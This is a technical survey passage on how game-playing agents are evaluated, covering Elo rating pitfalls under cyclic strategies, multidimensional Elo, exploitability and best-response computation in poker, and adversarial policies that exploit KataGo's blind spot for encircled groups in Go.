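The agents are the same in all three rows. In the first row, the rating rises steadily, as Unity tells developers to expect, but the agents make no lasting improvement. A steady rise is therefore at best a necessary sign of progress, and whether it is evidence of anything more depends on the schedule.

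The ratings alone don't show whether strategies form a cycle. Hamilton and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed schedule connecting all the agents, there is exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. Actual ratings fluctuate around these values but don't drift away, however cyclic the game. This may be why *RoboPhD* (2026), which uses Elo to select among evolving programs that write database queries, lists as an advantage that Elo "naturally accommodates rock-paper-scissors dynamics". Elo does accommodate them in the sense that the ratings remain stable. But with even pairing, the three programs in the cycle get equal ratings, and with uneven pairing, their ranking depends on who plays whom and how often.

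The theorem assumes a fixed schedule, but the schedule often changes in self-play, where the training algorithm may choose opponents by how recent or difficult they are. Hamilton and colleagues note that ratings may not settle when organisers pair players by their current ratings.

### A chain rating in practice

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) report both a chain rating and a check against outside opponents. They trained a Go program on a 9×9 board to win by as many points as possible. After every 2,000 self-play games, the newly trained network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it if it won at least 55% of them. They calculated the rating from these matches alone. A 55% win rate corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points, so each promotion added at least 35 points, and the curve of promoted networks could not go down even if their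 play got worse.

The 56th promoted network reached a rating of 4,720. Pasqualini and colleagues then had their best network play 200 games against four networks from SAI, their earlier Go program, with ratings of about 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 3,500. It won 98.5%, 92.5%, 48% and 15.5% of its games against them, which put its rating at roughly 2,950. If 4,720 had been right on that scale, the network would have lost to the 3,000-rated opponent about once in 20,000 games.

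They had expected some inflation and attribute it to a "positive bias" in ratings from promotion matches, not to cycles. Other explanations are possible. A challenger no better than the current best has about a 2.5% chance of winning 220 games out of 400, and the run produced around 700 challengers, so some of the promotions were probably luck. The two scales may also have different zero points. Matches between networks several promotions apart would help to separate these explanations. If luck alone caused the inflation, later networks would still beat earlier ones, only by less than the ratings predict, whereas in a cycle some later networks would lose to earlier ones.

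Elo ratings recorded during training can be misleading in other small games too. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) compared several versions of AlphaZero-style training on games such as Othello and Connect Four. In 5×5 Connect Four, the Elo rating recorded during training fell even as the networks' training error went down. According to the paper, a separate tournament is more informative because it avoids the self-play bias, but a tournament held after training can't guide the run.

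### Giving each agent more than one number

If one number can't represent a cycle, the obvious fix is to use more. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *multidimensional Elo*, which in its simplest form gives each agent a rating and a position in a plane. The predicted log-odds of A beating B are

r_A − r_B + a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

where (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) are the two positions. The last two terms are the payoff of the disc game. The model therefore adds one disc game to the usual ratings, and adding more planes lets it represent more complicated cycles.

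They fitted it to published results for eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival program, Zen. Three of the eight form a cycle: AlphaGo with its value network (which estimates who is winning), AlphaGo with its policy network (which proposes moves), and Zen.

| | Actual win rate | Predicted by Elo | Predicted by multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value network against policy network** | 70% | 41% | 72% |
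| **Policy network against Zen** | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| **Zen against value network** | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. It rates the policy network highest of the three, although the value network beats it in 70% of their games. Multidimensional Elo predicts the right winner in all three pairings. Across all eight programs, it cuts the overall distance between predicted and actual win rates from 0.85 to 0.35.

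This is good evidence that real Go programs can form a cycle and that ordinary Elo ratings don't show it, but weaker evidence for the new model. The model uses 24 numbers, three for each of the eight programs, to describe 28 pairings, so a close fit is not surprising. Balduzzi and colleagues don't describe a test on pairings left out of the fit.

Bertrand and colleagues hid 20% of the entries in payoff matrices from a wide range of games and tested how well each model predicted them. Their own model, which uses disc games without a separate Elo rating, was more accurate than Elo on average, with the largest gains in strongly cyclic games such as Colonel Blotto. In Connect Four, the model's extra parameters did not improve the predictions, and the researchers could not explain why.

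### The case for plain Elo

The strongest defence of Elo is that it can predict games well even though its assumptions are false. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested whether fixed ratings could have generated the results in eight datasets, including online chess and Go, professional tennis, Scrabble, StarCraft and human votes comparing language models, and rejected the hypothesis for all eight. They then had several rating systems predict each game from the games before it, and the simple systems often did best.

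The score is the average prediction error, so lower is better, and guessing 50% every time gives 0.693. Elo scored 0.571 on StarCraft and 0.624 on tennis, while a version of multidimensional Elo scored 0.583 and 0.637. Multidimensional Elo did slightly better than Elo on chess and Go, but TrueSkill beat both. Like Elo, TrueSkill ranks players by a single number, but it also tracks how uncertain that number is. Multidimensional Elo clearly beat all the single-number systems only on Hearthstone, a card game, where the dataset has 27 types of deck with about 4,600 games each.

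Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into two parts. The first is the error of the best ratings in hindsight, which is large if the model is wrong. The second is *regret*, the extra error from having to learn the ratings along the way. Because Elo is gradient descent on a convex error (one without false minima), its average regret is at most a constant times √(N/T) for N players and T games. This bound holds even if players change over time or no fixed ratings fit the results. A richer model has a lower error in hindsight but more to learn. When most pairs of players have never met, as in online chess, regret is the larger part of the error and the simpler model predicts better.

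That explanation is convincing for human leaderboards, but self-play evaluations often have much more data. In Ding's badminton experiments, each checkpoint played 6,000 rallies. Tang and colleagues found that richer models tend to catch up with Elo once the dataset has more than about 1,000 games per player, and multidimensional Elo predicted better than ordinary Elo on densely sampled results from 888 AlphaStar agents. With that much data, a researcher can also find the cycles directly in the table of win rates, without fitting a model.

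A more basic limitation is that predictive accuracy covers only the matches that people arrange. The chain rating in the cyclic example predicts every match in its data perfectly, since each new checkpoint does win 75% of the time. It fails only on matches that nobody played, such as checkpoint 10 against checkpoint 1. Human ladders share this limitation to some extent. In the chess data, most games were between players ranked within 20 percentile points of each other, so comparisons between distant players depend largely on chains of intermediate players.

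Tang and colleagues give an example in which Elo ranks two players in the wrong order even though the game has no cycles. Player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else, but the two never play each other. Player 3 plays only player 5, and wins 99% of those games. Player 2 is compared with player 5 through player 4. Player 2 wins 70% of its games against player 4, which wins only 51% of its games against player 5. With unlimited data, Elo rates player 3 about 640 points above player 2.

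Error bars don't show whether the schedule of games has distorted the ratings. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games and estimated the uncertainty by resampling them. The intervals for players 2 and 3 were hundreds of points apart, but in the wrong order. Such intervals measure how much the ratings would vary if the same schedule were repeated, so they don't account for errors caused by the schedule itself.

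### Frozen opponents

Many researchers avoid the problem of shifting schedules by rating every checkpoint against the same fixed opponents. For example, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which trains StarCraft II agents from recorded games, computed the ratings of a set of reference agents once, with the game's "very hard" built-in bot fixed at 1000. A new agent plays all the reference agents, and its rating is the number that best predicts its results given those fixed ratings.

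Rating checkpoints against fixed reference opponents removes the runaway growth of the chain rating. If checkpoint 1 is the only reference opponent in the cyclic example, and its rating is 0, the ratings of successive checkpoints go 0, +191, −191, 0 and so on. With one reference agent for each of the three strategies, all rated equally, the curve is flat. A developer could see from either result that the run was making no overall progress. But someone who saved only checkpoints 1 and 11 would see a gain of 191 points, which holds against checkpoint 1 but not against opponents that play differently.

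Ratings against fixed opponents can also reveal a plateau. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports 28 successive ratings from a late training run, measured against fixed Stockfish settings. The first 14 averaged 2,373.7 and the last 14 averaged 2,376.7. Individual ratings are noisy. Between two earlier checkpoints, 900 and 1020, the rating rose by 16 points when the program searched 64 times per move but fell by 52 when it searched 400 times. Each of these ratings came from 100 games and is uncertain by roughly 50 points either way, so neither change is good evidence that the program got stronger or weaker.

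Ding used a shared pool to compare two ways of choosing training opponents, with five runs of each. Agents that trained mostly against recent checkpoints stopped improving after about 3 million steps, while agents that switched to a wider range of past opponents kept improving until 5 or 6 million. Ding relies only on large and lasting gaps between the rating curves (a 50-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 57%) and treats the ratings as summaries of the full table of win rates.

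*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes one baseline agent's rating at 1000 but warns that Elo ratings remain highly sensitive to which other agents are in the tournament. In its preliminary experiments, the ratings of unchanged agents could shift significantly when other agents joined or left. The fixed rating gives the scale a reference point, but the differences between ratings still depend on the whole pool. The study therefore advises against comparing Elo ratings across papers unless the tournaments were identical.

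Freezing the whole pool keeps those distances constant, but the rating is still an average over the chosen opponents. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) rates game-playing programs against frozen ladders of human competitors in 12 games and awards a gold medal for first place. It states that a gold medal doesn't show that the program would beat the human leader head to head or that it plays optimally. A program can take first place by collecting more points from the rest of the ladder, as player 2 did in Bertrand and colleagues' example.

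A frozen pool can also become too weak. An agent that wins every game has no finite rating, because a higher number always fits the results slightly better. *AlphaStar Unplugged* advises adding stronger reference agents when this happens. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* instead adds one imaginary draw against an opponent of average rating. The draw keeps the rating finite, but the rating still can't measure how much better the agent is than the pool.

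The choice of pool matters most when all its members come from the same training process. *Impartial Games* (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps, and rated each new agent against all the earlier ones. The ratings generally rose during training, but the study describes them as relative to that pool. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) also raises the concern that if all the players use a restricted set of strategies, their ratings may not reflect how they would do against other opponents.

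*Scaling Laws* tested whether the AlphaZero agents' shared habits had produced its relationship between network size and rating in Connect Four, a game that a computer can solve. It built a series of opponents from a perfect solver by adding different amounts of randomness, from flawless play down to random moves, then recomputed the ratings without any games between two AlphaZero agents. The relationship still appeared, which is good evidence that the shared habits didn't produce it. But the solver-based opponents also share a single strategy, and the paper acknowledges that this introduces its own bias.

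## What does exploitability measure, and when can it be computed?

An agent's Elo rating depends on which opponents are in the pool. Exploitability avoids this by testing each agent against the opponent that scores highest against it, out of all possible opponents. A computer can find that opponent in microseconds for a toy card game, but in no-limit poker or Go, nobody can be sure of having found it.

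### Why the value of the game cancels

An agent's exploitability is the value of the game minus what the agent earns against a best response. In a symmetric game the value is zero, so exploitability is what the best response wins. But in most card and board games the two seats differ, and finding the value is generally as hard as solving the game. Researchers avoid having to find the value by adding up the agent's shortfalls in both seats.

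Let v be the value of the game to the first player and −v its value to the second. Suppose a best response holds the agent to an average payoff of a in the first seat and b in the second. The agent's shortfalls are then v − a and −v − b. When they are added, v cancels and the sum is −(a + b), which is the best response's total winnings over the two seats. Researchers call this sum *NashConv*, and in two-player games exploitability is usually half of it.

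Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) report in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's marks, is worth about 0.667 to the first player. If a best response held an agent to 0.5 in the first seat and −0.8 in the second, the agent would fall short of the value of each seat by 0.167 and 0.133, or 0.3 in total. Adding the best response's own winnings, −0.5 and 0.8, also gives 0.3 and doesn't require knowing the game's value. The agent's NashConv is therefore 0.3, and its exploitability is half that, 0.15.

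Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, so one seat is enough:

| Chance of rock, paper, scissors | Best response | Exploitability | Average result against "always rock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, 0, 0** | Paper | 1 | 0 |
| **0.5, 0.3, 0.2** | Paper | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **⅓, ⅓, ⅓** | Any move | 0 | 0 |

Against the middle strategy, paper beats rock 50% of the time and loses to scissors 20% of the time, for a gain of 0.3. Scissors and rock both lose on average.

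A match between "always rock" and the equal mixture can't separate them, although they have the highest and lowest exploitability in the table. The middle strategy does better against "always rock" than the equal mixture does, even though the equal mixture is unbeatable. Exploitability measures how much an agent can lose, not how much it would win from a weak opponent.

In the disc game, an agent's exploitability equals its distance from the centre times the disc's radius. It therefore rises for the plain self-play agent and falls for the agent with a magnet, although their lists of wins and losses were identical.

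### Exact computation

With the agent's strategy fixed, a program can find the best response by working backwards from the end of the game. Hidden information complicates this, because the opponent must use the same strategy in all the situations it can't tell apart. To choose that strategy, the program weights each situation by how likely the agent's play is to lead to it.

In the three-card version of poker, played with a king, a queen and a jack, each player puts in one chip, and a bet is one more. Suppose the agent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack half the time. When an opponent playing the best response holds the queen and faces a bet, the agent is twice as likely to have the king as the jack. Calling costs one chip and may win the three in the pot, so on average it gains ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 1, or a third of a chip, compared with folding. If the agent bluffed only a third of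 the time, calling would gain nothing over folding, and the opponent could no longer exploit the agent in this way.

A full computation repeats this step at every decision. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the standard method, which carries forward the probability that the agent reaches each point with each possible hand. At the end of the game, it multiplies the payoffs by these probabilities. It then works back to the start, keeping the value of the best action where the best response chooses and adding up the values of the branches where the agent or chance chooses. The final value at the start is what the best response wins.

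Computing exploitability takes one visit to each state of the game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that this takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker, a toy game with a six-card deck. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has 9.17 × 10^17 states. A computer that examined three billion states a second would need about ten years.

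Johanson and colleagues brought that down to about a day. Their largest speedup came from looking up the opponent's strategy once for all the hands a player could hold, of which there are up to 1,326. The opponent can't see the player's two cards, so its strategy is the same for all of them. They estimate that this made the computation about 110 times faster. Sorting the hands by strength avoided comparing every pair at the end of the game and made that part 7.7 times faster. Treating interchangeable suits as one shrank the game tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work split into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, or 76 days for one processor and just over a day for 72.

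Such reductions in computation are not enough for no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets. The version played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than 10^160 decision points.

### Poker programs that won matches and were easy to exploit

Until 2011, nobody had measured the exploitability of any serious limit hold'em program, and developers had judged their programs by tournaments. When Johanson and colleagues ran their method on entrants from the 2010 competition, programs that had looked almost equal differed widely in exploitability. The table gives results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. Rockhopper was the top-ranked program.

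| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| **Hyperborean (first entry)** | −3 | 135 |
| **Hyperborean (second entry)** | −1 | 141 |
| **GGValuta** | −7 | 237 |
| **Rockhopper** | 0 | 300 |
| **GS6** | −37 | 318 |
| **PULPO** | −9 | 399 |
| **Littlerock** | −77 | 422 |

For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and a strong professional aims to win 50. Rockhopper finished ahead of both Hyperborean entries, although a best response could win more than twice as much against it as against either of them. PULPO was the second most exploitable program in the table, but it won the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings against the whole field. Its developers had accepted a weaker worst case in return for better results against weak opponents. The two measures are somewhat related, since Littlerock came last on both, but the match results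 don't show the gap between 135 and 399.

Beating humans didn't guarantee low exploitability either. The program Polaris beat professional players at limit hold'em in 2008. Johanson and colleagues later measured the five strategies it had switched between, and found that a best response would have won between 227 and 264 milliblinds per game from each. They add that an opponent who didn't know a program's complete strategy in advance would be unlikely to win close to that much. Exploitability is the most an agent can lose on average, and a human opponent may win far less.

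Exact measurement also showed that further training could make these programs more exploitable. Most of them solved a simplified poker game, which treated similar hands as the same hand, and then used the solution in the real game. As the solving algorithm ran, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the real game it fell quickly and then slowly rose again. A developer who measured only the simplified game would have trained past the best strategy without noticing. Johanson and colleagues compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on other data.

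By 2015 a program called Cepheus had essentially solved limit hold'em, using more than 900 processor-years of computation and 11 terabytes of storage. For no-limit hold'em, researchers could still evaluate programs only by having them play matches.

### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes *local best response*, an attacker that looks one action ahead instead of finding the true best response. It needs the agent's strategy, meaning the probability of each action with each hand the agent might hold.

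The attacker starts by treating all the agent's possible hands as equally likely. Each time the agent acts, the attacker multiplies the probability of each hand by the chance that the agent would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For example, if the agent raises with aces nine times as often as with a particular weak hand, a raise multiplies the odds of aces over that hand by nine.

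On its turn, the attacker works out what each action is worth, assuming nobody bets again afterwards. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is no bet to match, and the attacker would win 40% of showdowns against the hands the agent may hold. Checking is worth 4 chips. Suppose also that the agent would fold half the time to a bet of 10, and that the attacker would win only 30% of showdowns against the stronger hands that call. The bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10), or 4.5 chips, so the attacker bets.

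A best response does at least as well as any legal strategy, including the attacker's. The attacker's average winnings over many hands are therefore a lower bound on what a best response would win, however crude the attacker's assumptions are.

The lower bounds from local best response showed that leading programs were highly exploitable. In the 2016 competition, every match between the top three programs ended with a margin below 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Lisý and Bowling tested the programs in second and third place, Slumbot and Act1. Local best response won about 4,020 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, while a player who always folds would have lost 750. Act1 had lost to Slumbot in the competition but lost less to local best response. This looks like another reversal between match results and exploitability, but the evidence is weaker than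 the 2010 figures because both numbers are lower bounds and a better attack might reverse the order.

In the same experiments, several attacks won less than they could have from weak players. A player who always calls can lose about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response won only 34 from this player when allowed to bet from the first round, because it went all in as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, and sometimes lost after later cards were dealt. When it could not bet until the third of the four betting rounds, it won 49. Against Slumbot, an attacker with 56 bet sizes available throughout the hand won 763 thousandths of a big blind a hand, which alone would suggest that Slumbot was about as exploitable as a player who always folds. The figure of 4,020 came from an attacker that could bet only the size of the pot or all its chips, and only in the last two rounds.

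Local best response can even lose to the agent it is attacking. One program in the experiments distinguished every possible hand, but its strategy covered only a few bet sizes. Local best response, using those same sizes, lost 536 a hand to it. A true best response with the same sizes, which researchers could compute in this case, would have won 90. An attacker with 56 sizes then won 2,403 in the last two rounds. The losing attack alone would have made the program look very hard to beat. A failed attack doesn't show whether the agent has no weakness or the attack failed to find one.

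### Learning the best response

Local best response depends on rules of thumb about poker. Timbers and colleagues instead trained an agent to find the best response. The agent under test stays fixed, so the learner can treat it as part of the environment, and finding the best response becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner.

Their attacker is a variant of AlphaZero. To choose a move, it samples the agent's hidden cards from the exact probabilities implied by the agent's strategy. It then simulates a continuation of the game, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It repeats this hundreds of times with fresh samples and favours the move that the search visited most. The results of the games train the network, which improves later searches. The attacker must sample the cards because if it searched with the agent's real cards, it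 would win more than any legal opponent could, and its winnings would no longer be a lower bound on exploitability.

Timbers and colleagues first tried the method on two games small enough to check its results, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, a bluffing game about hidden dice. The two target agents were one that chose its moves at random and one trained for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The figures are NashConv values, so they sum over both seats.

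| Game | Agent | True NashConv | Found by the learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leduc poker** | Random | 4.74 | 4.07 |
| **Leduc poker** | A2C | 4.78 | 4.46 |
| **Liar's Dice** | Random | 1.56 | 1.47 |
| **Liar's Dice** | A2C | 1.58 | 1.53 |

In both games, the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than random play. The figures are exact, so they have no sampling noise, but the gaps are small, and another training run might have produced an agent slightly less exploitable than random play. The safer conclusion is that 100,000 games of training did not improve the agent's worst-case performance.

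The last column shows that comparing lower bounds can be misleading. In Leduc poker, the attack's lower bound on exploitability is 0.39 higher for the A2C agent than for random play, about ten times the true difference. Most of that 0.39 arises because the attack fell further short of the true exploitability against random play than against the A2C agent.

Timbers and colleagues also matched the A2C agent against a strategy from CFR+, an algorithm that computes near-equilibrium play. The CFR+ strategy won by an average of 0.72 per game in Leduc poker and 0.655 in Liar's Dice. A best response would have averaged about 2.39 and 0.79, half the agent's NashConv in each game. CFR+ therefore collected roughly 30% of the available winnings in Leduc poker and over 80% in Liar's Dice. The match results alone would make the agent look about equally weak in both games. An equilibrium strategy limits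 its own losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes, which is also why the equal mixture only ties with "always rock".

In a version of hold'em with few bet sizes, the learned attack and local best response each underestimated the exploitability of a different player. Against a random player, the learned attack found 99% of the true exploitability and local best response found 65%. Against a player who always calls, the learned attack found 69% and local best response found 99%, because local best response assumes exactly that behaviour. It is therefore safer to run several kinds of attack and keep the highest figure.

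Training an attacker takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, about five million times as long as the exact computation. For chess and Go, each attack used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. Timbers and colleagues see no strong case for training an attacker where exploitability can be computed exactly.

### Two chess players with the same exploitability

A strong player and a weak one can be equally exploitable, as Timbers and colleagues point out. Suppose one chess program plays at grandmaster level but always makes the same move in the same position, and a single obscure sequence of moves beats it. Another program resigns on its first turn. The best response to the first program plays the obscure sequence and wins every game. The best response to the second also wins every game, so both programs are maximally exploitable.

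In poker, exploitability varies by degree because good play mixes actions, and an opponent can profit only from errors in the mixture. In a game without chance or hidden information, one flaw in a deterministic strategy is enough for an opponent to win every game. Exploitability in such games therefore separates perfect players from imperfect ones but does little to distinguish among the imperfect ones, which include every chess program.

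Timbers and colleagues propose to measure how hard an agent's weakness is to find, for instance by how much training the attacker needs. In their Go experiments, the attack took longer to succeed when the target searched more before each move, which fits the idea that stronger players are harder to exploit. But the difficulty also depends on the attacker. In chess, their attacker beat an agent saved early in training but never beat the later ones. They suspect that it got no useful feedback because it started from scratch and never won a game. So the difficulty of finding an exploit is comparable between two agents only if the same method attacks both, and a person with a good idea may find one with much less effort.

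### Comparing training algorithms

Leduc poker is so small that an agent can learn a precise answer for each of its few hundred situations. In a large game, an agent has to play well in situations it has never met. Rudolph and colleagues wanted exact measurements in games closer to these larger ones, so they wrote fast programs for five games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice, two versions of phantom tic-tac-toe, and two versions of a 3×3 form of the connection game Hex in which players can't see each other's pieces. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, and computing an agent's exploitability takes 30 to 90 seconds.

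Rudolph and colleagues used these games to test the common belief that games with hidden information need special algorithms. Plain self-play can fail completely in such games, for the same reasons that it cycles in rock-paper-scissors. Researchers had therefore built algorithms based on fictitious play, PSRO and counterfactual regret minimisation, the family that includes CFR+. Rudolph's team suspected that ordinary *policy-gradient* methods, which make an action more likely when it led to a better result than expected, would do as well if tuned properly.

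They tuned seven algorithms equally, trying 50 random settings for each algorithm in each game, with three runs per setting. They then gave each of the five best settings ten fresh runs. The experiment took 7,000 runs and more than 345,000 processor-hours. None of the specialised algorithms outperformed the three policy-gradient methods, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent. The regret-minimisation algorithm was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was uncompetitive in nearly every game. Neural fictitious play and R-NaD, a method that regularises self-play in a different way, occasionally matched the policy-gradient methods.

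All three winning methods limit how far the policy moves in one update and reward it for staying random, so their success does not show that naive self-play works. The useful settings called for more randomness than is usual in single-agent problems. The reward for randomness has much the same effect as pulling the policy toward the uniform strategy. Rudolph and colleagues think earlier researchers may have missed these settings partly because they tuned their methods using matches between agents, where cycles make it hard to tell which setting is better.

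The evidence is strong for these five games and this amount of training. But four of the games are close relatives, and each special family had only one representative. Every run also stopped after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving. The researchers had predicted the outcome before doing the tuning, though they published every run. Matches between the best agents ranked them in much the same order as exploitability did, so the two measures often agree.

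In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) later used the same games to test a fix for a weakness in PPO. PPO evaluates an action using the rest of the game, which depends on random choices both players made later. In chess those choices become more predictable as the agents improve, but in a bluffing game good players keep choosing randomly, so the evaluation stays noisy. Fan and Farina replaced the sampled later choices with an average over all the actions the players could have taken. In three of the large games, with five runs each, this brought exploitability more than 15% below that of four tuned alternatives.

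For no-limit hold'em, Fan and Farina could report only a match result. Their agent beat the 2022 version of Slumbot by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, give or take 19, over a million hands. They don't consider this a decisive win. Local best response had won about 4,000 thousandths per hand against the 2016 version, so a lead of 33 over one opponent doesn't show whether the new agent would lose thousands to an attacker designed to exploit it.

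*EMAgnet* (2026) tested a moving magnet, which pulls the policy towards a running average of its own past parameters instead of towards uniform play. This gave significantly lower exploitability in every game tested except a biased form of rock-paper-scissors, where the methods did not differ significantly. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because it counts as ahead if either the latest policy or the average has the lowest exploitability. The results are still good experimental support for an approach that has no known proof of convergence.

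Another way to get exact figures for harder problems is to build a large game around a small one. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) turns every decision in three-card poker and the bidding game Goofspiel into a walk across a grid. To bet, for example, an agent has to reach a particular square. This makes learning much harder, because an agent that moves at random rarely carries out any plan. But only the probability of ending up at each square affects the result, so the researchers can translate the agent's behaviour back into the small game and compute its exploitability there. The grid makes movement and exploration harder, but the strategy is still that of a small game.

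Where exploitability can't be computed exactly, researchers estimate it by training attackers. For a 13-card version of Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship, *NashDreamer* trained ten equally trained attackers against each seat of every agent and added the best result from each seat. In Goofspiel, this total was 0.356 against agents trained with R-NaD alone and 0.168 against agents that also practised inside a learned model of the game. Direct matches showed no difference between the two kinds of agent. *NashDreamer* treats the attack figures as the better guide to quality, but warns that they are lower bounds on exploitability and can be compared only between agents whose attackers had the same amount of training.

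Measuring exploitability can also reveal side effects of a change. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and improve game-playing programs. They selected programs by how well they did against a series of fixed opponents, without considering exploitability. Adding one evolved component, which guessed an opponent's hidden cards from the opponent's actions, raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. They attribute this to the program being misled by bluffs, because it infers an opponent's cards from the opponent's bets.

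## Can a highly rated agent still be easy to beat?

Nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability, so researchers estimate its worst case by training an attacker against it and counting the attacker's wins. They have done this to AlphaZero and to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Both attackers won most of their games, although the KataGo attacker loses to beginners.

### The lower-rated AlphaZero was harder to exploit

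Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker that could exploit their AlphaZero Go agents at every search budget they tried. The 2022 version of their study compares two Go agents that learned to evaluate positions differently. One learned from the final result of each game, as the original AlphaZero did, and the other learned from its own estimate 25 moves later. The first agent won only 23.25% of their games against each other, which puts it 207 Elo points behind the second. But the attacker won about 40% of its games against the second agent and about 20% against the first.

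Both figures are lower bounds, and a better attack raised them a great deal. Timbers and colleagues started the attacker against an AlphaZero that ran one simulation per move, then increased AlphaZero's budget in stages to 800 simulations. The attacker's win rate reached around 90%.

It is unclear how strong that AlphaZero was, because it had never played KataGo or a human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated its strength by adding Elo differences along chains of other programs. A chain from the program GnuGo gave 3,174, or roughly 300th in the world. Two chains from another program, Pachi, gave 3,419 and 3,813, while the top human had 3,845. The estimates differ by more than 600 points because this method assumes that log-odds add up from one opponent to the next. Wang and colleagues also read the graph of the staged attack differently,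 as showing a 65% win rate against AlphaZero with the full 800 simulations and 90% only against AlphaZero without search. The AlphaZero result therefore leaves open whether a clearly superhuman program can be this vulnerable.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo provides firmer evidence. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and chooses moves with a tree search measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman beyond 128 visits per move, and that with 512 it would be rated more than 600 Elo points above the top-ranked human. These estimates also come from chains of ratings, but the margin is much larger.

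The attacker is an *adversarial policy*, a strategy trained to make one particular opponent play badly. In the game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training and play, it could run KataGo's neural network on any position and see the output, but it could not read the network's weights. KataGo stayed fixed. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

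The attacker was an approximate best response of the kind described in the previous section. Its network started from random weights and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. Wang and colleagues first trained it against a weak, early KataGo checkpoint that played without search. They moved on to stronger checkpoints as the attacker improved, then raised KataGo's search budget in steps to 131,072 visits.

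The finished attacker used 600 visits per move. Its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **No search** | 100% | 1,000 |
| **4,096** | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| **1 million** | 82% | 50 |
| **10 million** | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. More search helps, but this much is impractical.

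Training the attacker took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The attacker trained on about 1 million games, roughly 2% of KataGo's 56.6 million.

### A blind spot for loops

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. The attacker begins by placing a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring, with moves that a person who had played for a few months might find.

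KataGo's network misjudges these positions. For most of the game, it typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network adds up liberties by passing information from stone to stone. Around a ring, this process would not detect that it had returned to its starting point, so it would count the same liberties repeatedly and the network would rate the group as very safe.

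Wang and colleagues also tested whether more search would help KataGo find a winning move. They took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, each from the last point where it could still have won, and gave it 1 billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five.

A weaker version of KataGo was sometimes harder for the attacker to beat. Partway through training, the attacker consistently beat two strong checkpoints that played without search, while its win rate against a much earlier checkpoint was falling. A Go expert on the team reviewed the games and concluded that the early checkpoint made more defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of them happened to save the threatened group even though it also missed the trap.

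### Beginners beat the attacker

One member of the team, a Go novice, played the attacker twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games in a month on the public Go server KGS, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. It was at a disadvantage in these games because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped the attacker much.

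The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and beginners beat the attacker. Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle like this because an attacker that was better at Go than KataGo could also have won 97% of its games against it.

The cycle is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the spinning-top picture, in which cycles become rare among the strongest players. But none of the samples that picture is based on included an opponent trained to beat one particular Go champion.

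### Other programs and human attackers

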